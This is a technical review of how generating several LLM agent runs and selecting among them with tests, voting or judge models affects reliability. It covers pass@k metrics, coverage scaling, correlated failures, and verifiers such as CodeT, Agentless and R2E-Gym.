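# Parallel candidate generation and testing as a way to make LLM agents more reliable: evidence and limits

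## What an agent attempt is and how reliability is measured

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over many turns. At each turn the model calls a tool, such as a command line, a file editor or a booking database, and reads the result before making its next call. Ordinary software, called the scaffold or harness, passes the model's calls to the tools and returns the results. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

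The same agent often fails a task on one attempt and solves it on another. Parallel candidate generation and testing methods take advantage of this variation. The system makes several attempts, or proposes several actions at each step, and then uses tests, votes or a judging model to choose among them. Most of the recent evidence comes from programming and command-line work, where a computer can check the result. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, which papers also call a trajectory, rollout or trial. A *candidate* is any of the runs, answers, code changes or single actions that the system chooses from.

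### Why two runs of one agent differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of an agent on the same issue from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The issue was a request for a small feature that would let users loop directly over the Paginator, a class that splits a long list into pages. The agent, Qwen3-32B in a minimal scaffold, received the text of the issue and a copy of the code. It wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or fragments of words) in both runs. At token 94, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent then searched a single file whose path it had assumed. This was the right file, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the syntax. In the second run, it searched the whole directory, read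 more of the surrounding code, found the correct place and solved the task.

This issue belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent solves an issue only if its code change (patch) makes certain failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that passed before. The agent doesn't see any of these tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because 59.4% of 138 issues that a strong model often failed had flawed tests or descriptions, and because leading models could reproduce some of the published fixes from memory (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

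The mechanism behind the Paginator case is general. A language model writes one token at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. Once two runs differ by a single token, every later distribution differs too, and soon the tool calls and the results that the model reads also differ. For DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by about the fifth token.

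Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, does not make an agent repeatable and can make it worse. At temperature 0, which both Paginator runs used, the model should always take the most probable token. But rounding errors, parallel hardware and the grouping of requests into batches still shift the probabilities slightly, which is enough to change a token. With DeepSWE-preview, lowering the temperature to 0 moved the typical first difference between runs only from token 5 to token 56, and the share of issues solved fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at either setting.

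The machine an agent runs on also causes results to vary. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this on the second version of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 hand-written command-line tasks, such as building the Linux kernel from source. Each task has an instruction, an isolated container, a reference solution and a test suite that checks the outcome (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). One Claude model attempted the tasks under six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits, and scored 6 percentage points higher without limits than under strict ones. Under strict limits, a brief spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The limits also favour some approaches over others. On one statistical task, some models start by installing many Python packages and run out of memory before writing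 any of the solution, while a run that programs the mathematics directly stays within the limits.

Results also vary between runs on tasks other than coding. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. Doubao, another model, scored 0.10 on all three of its runs. More attempts of the same kind could improve Qwen's best result but would probably help Doubao very little.

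### Generating, checking and delivering

The basic procedure has three steps. First, the agent acts as the *generator* and carries out n runs, each in its own copy of the environment and without access to the others. A *verifier* then accepts, rejects or scores each candidate. The verifier may be a proof checker, a test suite, a model trained to give scores, or a general model acting as judge. Finally, the system returns the candidate with the best score, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Returning nothing can be useful, because a programmer who receives a wrong patch may not realize that work remains.

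Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, studied this procedure under the name repeated sampling, and for repository issues they counted one entire multi-turn run as one sample. Success requires both what they call coverage, meaning that at least one candidate is correct, and what they call precision, meaning that the system can identify the correct candidate. In principle, a model that gives every possible text a non-zero probability would eventually achieve coverage with unlimited samples.

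The set-up requires an environment that can be copied, which is easy for a repository but not for a customer's actual flight booking. It also requires a verifier that works without the benchmark's hidden tests, because those are used to score the result afterwards and nobody has them in ordinary use.

Researchers developed these steps on single answers, before multi-turn agents were common. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested the code-writing model Codex on 164 short Python problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem, and 70.2% when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 samples passed the tests. Both figures are values of pass@k, a measure that Kulal and colleagues had used in 2019. Later in 2021 Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a verifier to estimate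 how likely a solution to a school mathematics problem was to be right. Choosing the solution it ranked highest out of 100 helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger, although with their smaller model accuracy began to fall beyond 400 solutions. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, generated up to a million programs per contest problem and discarded about 99% of them for failing the example tests in the problem statement. They grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used no verifier. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning and took the most common final answer, which raised the PaLM-540B model's score on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. This kind of voting requires answers that can match exactly,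 as numbers can, so it is hard to apply to code patches, where two correct ones seldom match line for line.

### Measures over several runs

*pass@1* is the share of tasks that a single run solves, averaged over runs. On a benchmark, a task counts as solved if the result passes the hidden tests, even if those tests are flawed. Many papers estimate pass@1 from one run per task, which is unreliable. Bjarnason and colleagues made ten runs per issue for each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, 60,000 runs in all. Each combination's score on the 500 issues varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. They calculate that reliably detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. The gains reported for selection methods are sometimes this small, so the number of runs behind a figure matters.

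*pass@k*, or *coverage*, is the share of tasks for which at least one of k runs is correct. Making exactly k runs and counting gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues make a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and ask how often a random choice of k from these n would contain a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. Suppose an agent solves a task in 3 of 10 runs. Of the 252 possible sets of five runs, 21 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.832. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is biased. The observed rate varies around the true one, and because (1 − p)^k is convex, this variation raises the average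 estimate of the probability that all k runs fail, so the formula underestimates pass@k on average.

*pass^k* is the share of tasks for which all k runs are correct. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which handle the same request many times and must follow the company's rules each time. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the proportion of sets of k runs that contain only successes. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success among several proposals is enough, and pass^k where users expect good behaviour every time.

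Pass@k and pass^k can be very different for the same agent. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability 0.8 on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that five runs all fail is 0.2^5, or 0.00032, so pass@5 is 0.9997. The probability that all five succeed, pass^5, is 0.8^5, or about 0.33.

The example assumes the same probability of success on every task, but in a benchmark that probability varies between tasks, so pass@5 and pass^5 cannot be calculated from pass@1 alone. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the other 20% also has a pass@1 of 0.8, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 0.8. Real agents fall between these two cases. Devstral-2, in one configuration, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If it had had a 63.5% chance of solving every issue, its pass@5 would have been 99% and its pass^5 only 10%.

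### Accuracy after selection

When a user receives one result out of five runs, the relevant measure is *best-of-n accuracy* (Best@n), the share of tasks for which the verifier's highest-scoring candidate is correct. Neither pass@5 nor pass^5 measures this.

With the agent from the example, choosing among the five candidates at random gives a success rate of 0.8, the same as a single run. An *oracle*, a hypothetical selector that always finds a correct candidate when there is one, gives 0.9997. The worst possible verifier selects a wrong candidate whenever one is present, so it delivers a correct result only when all five are correct, which gives 0.33. A system that uses five times the computation can therefore do worse than a single run. Pass@n and pass^n are the upper and lower limits for a selector that always delivers a candidate, and the verifier determines where between them the system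 falls.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, call the distance between pass@k and the accuracy an agent reaches when it must commit to one answer the verification gap. A convenient way to express how much of the possible gain a selector captures is the *recovered share*:

recovered share = (accuracy after selection − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1).

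The share of the available gain that a selector recovers is 0 for random choice, 1 for an oracle, and negative for a selector that does worse than random choice. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports results on SWE-bench Verified for a system in which a judging model compares finished runs in pairs and the winner is submitted. A single run solved 76.1% of the issues, the selected runs solved 78.2%, and an oracle would have solved 84.4%. The selector therefore recovered 2.1 of the 8.3 available points, about a quarter. All three figures come from the same pool of candidates, so the comparison is less noisy than one between separate sets of runs.

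The recovered share should be reported with the absolute figures, because a selector can recover nearly all of a very small gain. The share also doesn't measure how consistent the improved system is. Five runs plus a verifier form a larger agent, which can be given the same task repeatedly and has its own pass^k. If selection raises the success rate of the agent in the example from 0.8 to 0.9, it recovers half of the possible gain. The chance of five correct deliveries in a row then rises from 0.33 to 0.59, provided the larger agent's successes are independent across deliveries.

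## Sampling many candidates: how often one is right, and why failures repeat

Coverage, the upper limit for any selector, never falls with more runs. It usually rises more and more slowly, though, and on some tasks extra runs add nothing. How soon it levels off depends on how an agent's successes are spread across the tasks.

### How coverage grows

Brown and colleagues gave two Llama-3 models 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: two of mathematical word problems, one of formal proofs and one of competitive programming. To test agents, they used SWE-bench Lite, a set of GitHub issues that each need a change to only one file, and limited runs to 250 per issue to save money. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, in an open-source scaffold, solved 15.9% of the issues with one run. With 250 runs, at least one was correct for 56% of the issues. The best single-attempt system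 of the time solved 43%, but this comparison favours repeated sampling because that system could submit only one patch per issue.

Many of the curves roughly fit the formula

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where c is coverage, k is the number of runs, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and benchmark. Both constants are negative when coverage rises with k. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It would reach 65% at 1,000 runs and 90% only at nearly 900,000. This extrapolation illustrates the shape and is not a forecast. The formula also has no ceiling below 100%, so it cannot represent tasks that the agent will never solve.

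Newer models solve more issues in a single run, and extra runs stop helping sooner. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. A single run solved 67.0% of them. At least one of eight runs produced a correct patch for 79.0%, and doubling to sixteen runs raised this to 79.2%, a gain of one issue.

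Pooling runs from different agents can raise coverage much further. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that an oracle choosing among runs from the whole leaderboard of Terminal-Bench's second version would solve 98.9% of the tasks (88 of 89). The pool combines many models and harnesses, and no single agent has this coverage, but for almost every task at least one existing agent has found a solution.

### Why the same pass@1 can give very different coverage

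If an agent's pass@1 is 70%, its pass@5 is 99.8% when it has the same chance of solving every task, but only 70% when it always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures where a real benchmark falls between these extremes. If p is the agent's success probability on a task and s is the average of p over all tasks, then ρ = Var(p) / (s(1 − s)). ρ is 0 when every task has the same p, and 1 when every p is either 0 or 1. The middle row of the table assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for probabilities, with parameters 0.7 and 0.3.

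| Success probabilities | ρ | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0 | 70% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Bunched near 0% and 100% | 0.5 | 70% | 89.4% | 93.4% |
| 100% on some tasks, 0% on the others | 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this ordering is general. For more than one run, the chance of failing every time, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of p, so its average over tasks of varying difficulty is higher than its value at the average p. The formula 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is pass@1, therefore gives the highest coverage possible for that pass@1. Spreading the tasks further apart in difficulty, with the same average p, can only lower coverage.

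The difference can be large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed Brown and colleagues' published attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

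### Where the power law comes from

On a single task, the chance that every run fails falls quickly, because each independent run multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one run succeeds. With p = 0.3, it is 2.8% after ten runs and 0.08% after twenty. Average coverage across tasks improves far more slowly in the curves that Brown and colleagues fitted. These follow a power law, in which each doubling of k, the number of runs, shrinks the negative logarithm of coverage by the same factor. Near full coverage, this negative logarithm is about equal to the share of tasks still unsolved.

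*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both patterns can hold at once. Some tasks in the average have extremely low success probabilities, and after many runs these account for nearly all the remaining failures.

If tasks' success probabilities p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected share still unsolved after k runs is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). That is 9.1% after ten runs and 1.0% after a hundred. If every task had p = 0.5, the share would be 0.1% after ten runs. With the even spread, the tasks still unsolved after k runs mostly have p around 1/k or less, so cutting the remaining failures to a tenth takes about ten times as many runs.

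Schaeffer and colleagues prove a more general version. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law k^(−b), with b now positive, exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). A smaller b means that more tasks have p close to zero and that the average improves more slowly. They tested the explanation on 128 MATH problems with the Pythia family of language models. Individual problems followed exponential curves, the average followed a power law, and the distribution of success rates had the tail the theorem requires.

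The explanation suggests a way to forecast coverage with fewer attempts, by using a limited sample to estimate how success rates vary between tasks and then calculating the rest of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known exponent and recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of an ordinary curve fit. Iyengar used a related method on real attempts at mathematics and programming problems and found no such advantage. Based on 32 attempts per problem, its forecasts of coverage at up to 8,192 attempts were off by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for a fitted power law.

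### Tasks that more runs cannot reach

If p is exactly zero, repetition is useless. Sunkaraneni and colleagues make this precise by splitting the probability that k proposals contain nothing useful into two parts:

probability of a miss = B + R(k).

B is the share of cases, called blind spots, in which the generator has no chance of producing a useful candidate. R(k) is the probability that the generator had a chance but k attempts were too few. As k grows, R(k) shrinks to zero while B stays the same, so coverage approaches 1 − B, however good the selector is.

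In practice p can be zero, because many systems exclude the least probable tokens when sampling, even though a language model gives some probability to every possible text. Even when p is above zero, a value of one in a billion is useless with only sixteen runs. The Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, which Brown and colleagues tentatively attribute to a lack of code in the training data. The same family improved greatly on mathematics, where one model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, although some of the short numerical answers may have been lucky guesses.

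Tasks still unsolved when the curve flattens may not be blind spots. A task with a 17% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing all sixteen runs, and one with a 1% success rate has an 85% chance. GPT-5.4 nano's 79.2% at sixteen runs could therefore keep rising slowly over many more runs. For this reason, Sunkaraneni and colleagues treat the failures left after a finite number of runs as an upper limit on B, not an estimate of it.

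Repeated failures may also come from errors in the benchmark. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct could not reach 100% coverage on a set of grade-school mathematics problems because one reference answer was wrong. Iyengar found 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified that none of the 175 agent systems with published results had solved, and 67 that fewer than 5% had solved. Some may be very hard, but OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found many flawed tests, so the tests for some of these issues might reject correct patches.

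### Why separate attempts fail together

Runs that never exchange information can still fail for the same reason. Suppose an issue asks for a date in "the standard format" without naming one. An agent that uses the wrong format in one run is likely to use it in the next, and another model trained on similar text may too. Once the task and agent are fixed, the runs are independent, and Bay and Yearick measured almost no remaining dependence between attempts at the same problem. But all the runs share the task description and the model's tendencies, which can make the probability of success low for every run.

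Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions failed independently, several would very rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began.

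The two researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. The students also gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. Knight and Leveson stress in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures, so it did not show that voting is useless.

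In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They used the original specification with five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages, and generated one program from each of 69 combinations. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Programs written in different languages and by different agents shared failures, and Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

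Voting still reduced failures by about a factor of three. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while a group of three with majority voting failed on 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. However, if failures had been independent, with the same individual failure rates, the average group would have failed on less than one input in a million, so correlation removed most of the possible improvement. The experiment covers only one specification, which has been public for decades and may have been in the models' training data.

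### Errors shared across model families

Studies of question answering suggest that changing the model may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

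Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure, CAPA, is therefore

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities that each gives to every option. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and a positive score means they share mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the scores rise as models become more capable.

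Models with little else in common may choose the same wrong answer because a question has one especially tempting wrong option. An error in the answer key would also make two accurate models appear to share a mistake. The 60% figure applies only to cases where both models are wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens. Whether two failed candidates contain the same mistake makes no difference to coverage, but it matters greatly for voting, where identical wrong answers can form a majority.

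A more direct measure for coverage is whether two models struggle with the same tasks. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. On 38 of the 128 problems, both models had success rates below 5%.

### Ways to make candidates differ

Two candidates can look different and still fail in the same way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore separates structural diversity (how differently two programs are written) from behavioural diversity (whether they fail on different inputs). Only behavioural diversity can make a system more reliable.

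The simplest way to get more varied attempts is to raise the *temperature*, which helps only when the added variety outweighs any loss of accuracy in each attempt. There is evidence that this adds little variety. A 2024 study by Wu and others, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that code written by a language model varies less than the code in its training data, and that changing the temperature and other sampling settings did not remove this sameness.

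Developers can also vary the *prompt*, or ask for several different plans and start one run from each. This should help most when runs fail because they all start with the same poor approach. For example, a plan that starts by reproducing the bug may succeed where one that starts by editing the suspected function fails. But a new prompt cannot supply a requirement missing from the task description, and Wu and others found that changing prompts did not remove the sameness either.

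Changing the *harness* gives the model different tools, different information about the repository or a different way of testing its work. This can make an impossible task possible, for example when the original harness cannot open the type of file that contains the answer. Ron and colleagues found that failures can persist even when the harness, model and programming language all change. Because they changed all three together, their results do not show how much of the gain from voting came from the harness.

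A different *model* brings different training, and it can be worth adding even if it is weaker overall. Iyengar derives the condition for this. Suppose model A makes N runs, and p_A and p_B are the success probabilities of models A and B on a task. Moving a small part of A's budget to B raises coverage when the average over tasks of

(1 − p_A)^N · log(1 − p_B)

is lower than the average of the same expression with p_A in place of p_B inside the logarithm. The factor (1 − p_A)^N is the probability that all of A's runs fail. It is close to zero on tasks that A solves easily, so these hardly count. What matters is whether B does better than A on the tasks that A would probably still have failed. The same reasoning applies to a new prompt or harness.

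Iyengar measured only small gains from mixing models. Combining Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH added 1.6 percentage points, but would have added about 5 if the two models had failed independently. Across all the pairs tested, assuming independence overstated the gain by up to 7 points.

Mixing also leaves fewer runs for each model. Suppose only one of four models can solve a task, with a success probability of 0.3. Eight runs of that model would give a 94% chance of a correct candidate, but an equal split gives it two runs and a 51% chance. If nobody knows in advance which model suits the task, the split protects against giving every run to a model that can't solve it, but it lowers the success rate where one model was clearly the best choice.

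Geuter and Kornhardt (2025), in *ROBON*, tested such a split with four small models on five sets of reasoning questions, mostly mathematical. A trained scoring model chose the final answer, so the results reflect selection as well as coverage. With 256 answers per question, dividing them equally among the models gave an average accuracy of 56.0%, and best-of-n with one model gave 56.3%. Their own method, which reached 58.1%, adds candidates one at a time. At each step it compares the next answer from each model, using the scoring model and the answer's agreement with those already chosen, and adds the best. With 16 answers, the method did no better than a single model. It also can't generate all its candidates at once, because each choice depends on the ones before it.

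## Selecting a candidate by running it

A varied pool of candidates is useful only if the verifier can find a correct one in it. The most direct check is to run each candidate and examine the result. Such checks differ in how much they guarantee. A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid. A complete specification defines every acceptable output, although a system usually checks outputs against it for only some inputs. A project's existing tests show whether old behaviour still works. Tests that the model writes itself guarantee the least, because they may be based on a wrong interpretation of the task, but they are often the only tests that cover the user's new request.

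### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Lean's type checker checks each proof, and if the system also rejects proofs that assume extra axioms or contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, only valid proofs pass. The system can then select any of the n attempts that passes. If at least one attempt succeeds, the system finds it, so accuracy after selection equals coverage and the recovered share is 1.

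For a benchmark of open mathematical problems, the research group Epoch AI requires a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. A benchmark could instead ask for an object that a program can check, such as a graph with some unusual property. Most open problems don't have that form, and even for those that do, Epoch AI warns that such programs accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

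The formal statement can still be wrong. *Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a statement that passes the type checker, and may even have a complete proof, but does not mean what the original theorem meant. The cause is often a small slip, such as the missing brackets, wrong quantifiers and forgotten hypotheses listed in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of open problems in Lean. Other errors come from Lean's conventions. Its natural numbers include 0, and subtraction stops at 0, so 2 − 5 equals 0. A claim that a certain difference is never negative is then true in Lean even if the original claim is false.

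These mistakes are common when a model writes the statements. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), an informal online write-up, describes a test of Aristotle, Harmonic's automated prover, on 823 problems from a classic collection in analysis. Aristotle produced a complete proof that Lean accepted for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of the formal statements were correct, so in about a third of cases it had proved a different theorem.

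Experts make such errors too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 published theorems. Audits by AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the formal versions. They also found 7 other theorems that were false as published because the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

Running more proof attempts does not help when the statement to be proved is wrong. Every attempt fails if the statement is false, and if it is true but does not mean what was intended, a successful attempt proves the wrong theorem. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalised part of statistical learning theory, encountered three wrong statements that the AI agent had checked several times without finding the errors. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a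 person found counterexamples. The project recommends that people review each statement before any proof attempt and recheck it when a proof cannot be completed.

### Complete specifications and existing tests

A complete specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. A trusted reference program, like Knight and Leveson's, can replace the specification because it gives the right answer for any input.

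Even with a perfect specification, a limited set of test inputs can miss rare failures. A program that fails on 387 inputs in a million, the average in Ron and colleagues' experiment, has a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests. Finding a failure with 95% probability would take about 7,700 tests.

Few software issues come with a complete specification, but most established projects have *regression tests*, which check that features still work after a change. A patch that breaks one has probably damaged something. But a patch that changes nothing passes them all, so regression tests can only rule candidates out. They sometimes rule out a correct fix, because it may have to change behaviour that an old test checks for.

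### CodeT: agreement between solutions and tests

To check the new behaviour, the model has to write tests itself, and some of these will be wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, found a way to use such tests on short, self-contained programming problems. CodeT works in five steps:

1. The model writes many solutions to a problem, 100 in the main experiments.
2. The same model receives the problem again, with an empty function and the beginning of a test, and writes many tests. Each consists of an input and the output it expects.
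3. A computer runs every solution on every test.
4. Solutions that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
5. Each group's score is the number of solutions in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The system delivers any solution from the group with the highest score.

Suppose two solutions to a problem pass the same three tests. CodeT gives their group a score of 2 solutions × 3 tests = 6. A third solution passes four tests and scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore returns one of the first two, although the third passes more tests.

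The score is based on the idea that correct solutions behave alike, while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways and so rarely form large groups. This fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. In one problem, the task was to sort a list in ascending or descending order, depending on the "sum( first index value, last index value)". Three solutions correctly added the first and last values and passed 158 tests, for a score of 474. Four solutions added up the whole list and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552, so CodeT chose a wrong solution.

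On the 164 Python problems that OpenAI used to test Codex, CodeT raised the accuracy of the study's strongest model from 47.0% to 65.8%. At least one of the 100 solutions generated for each problem was correct for 92.1% of the problems, so CodeT achieved about 42% of the gain that perfect selection would have given. On much harder contest problems, with 1,000 solutions each, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%, although 13.9% of the problems had at least one correct solution.

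Test quality mattered a great deal. InCoder, a weaker model, solved 34.4% of a second set of Python problems when it selected among its solutions with its own tests, and 50.3% when it used tests from the strongest model. These models are now obsolete, but the method is still in use. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same agreement to discard invalid tests rather than to select solutions.

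### Agentless: regression and reproduction tests

Repository issues are harder to test than short functions because a test has to set up part of a large program. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) developed a selection procedure for these issues in *Agentless*, and later systems adopted it. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps rather than working as an agent. A model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, finds the code to change and writes 40 candidate patches, which the system then narrows down in three stages.

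The regression stage uses the project's own tests. Agentless runs them on the unmodified code to find which ones pass, then prompts the model to identify any of these that a correct fix might break. It excludes those and keeps the patches that fail the fewest of the remaining tests.

Agentless next uses a *reproduction test*, which should fail on the original code because of the reported bug and pass once a patch fixes it. The model writes 40 versions of the test. Agentless runs each on the original code, discards those that do not reproduce the issue, and picks the most common of the rest. It then keeps only the patches that pass this test, or ignores the test if none pass.

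Finally, Agentless delivers the most common of the remaining patches, ignoring differences in spacing, comments and layout when counting matches.

On the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, voting alone solved 77. Adding the regression tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction test raised it to 96. Perfect selection from the same patches would have solved 126. Most of the improvement over voting came from tests the model had written, even though many were faulty. Agentless found a test that reproduced the issue in 213 cases, but when Xia and colleagues ran these tests on the developers' real fixes, only 94 passed. They attribute this partly to issue descriptions that leave out details needed to recognise a correct solution.

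The system could not have filtered out the other 119 tests. It can confirm that a test fails on the broken code, but it cannot confirm that the test passes on repaired code without the correct patch, which it is still trying to find. Many faulty tests do no harm, because Agentless ignores a test that rejects every candidate. A faulty test does harm when it rejects the correct patches and accepts a wrong one.

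### R2E-Gym: combining tests with a judge

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared tests with a trained judging model on the same set of candidates, then combined the two. To generate the candidates, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It made 26 runs on each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. A single run solved 34.4% of the issues, and at least one of the 26 runs was correct for 64.4%, so selection could add up to 30 percentage points.

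For the test-based selector, Jain and colleagues trained a second agent to explore the repository and write scripts of ten tests each. A patch's test score is the number of these tests it passes. As in Agentless, regression tests filter the candidates, so any patch that does worse on them than the best candidates gets a test score of 0.

The judge is a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model that doesn't run any code. It reads the issue, the complete record of the run and the final patch, then predicts "YES" or "NO" for whether the patch is correct. Its score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

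Each selector improved on a single run and then levelled off as the number of runs grew. Tests reached 43.7% and the judge 42.8%. For the combined selector, the score of patch k is

combined score(k) = judge term(k) + test score(k).

The judge term equals the judge's score if the patch is among the n that the judge rates highest, and −∞ otherwise, which excludes every patch outside the top n. Test scores are whole numbers and the judge's score lies between 0 and 1, so the tests rank the remaining patches and the judge breaks ties. Suppose patches A, B and C are in the top n. A and B each pass six tests, and the judge gives them 0.3 and 0.8. Their totals are 6.3 and 6.8, so B wins. C passes five tests and gets 0.99 from the judge, so it comes third with 5.99. Patch D passes seven tests but is outside the top n, so its total is −∞.

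The combination solved 51.0% of the issues. Its recovered share is (51.0 − 34.4) / (64.4 − 34.4), or about 55%, nearly twice what either selector recovered alone.

| Selector | Issues solved | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single run) | 34.4% | 0% |
| Judge alone | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% | 31% |
| Judge with regression tests only | 47.4% | 43% |
| Combination, using tests from Agentless | 48.8% | 48% |
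| Combination without the top-n limit | 49.8% | 51% |
| Full combination | 51.0% | 55% |
| Oracle | 64.4% | 100% |

One percentage point here is five issues, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The gain of about 7 points from combining the two methods is much less likely to be noise. It makes sense because the methods have different weaknesses. Tests often give several patches the same score. The judge nearly always gives them different scores, but it can score a patch wrongly because of how the run reads.

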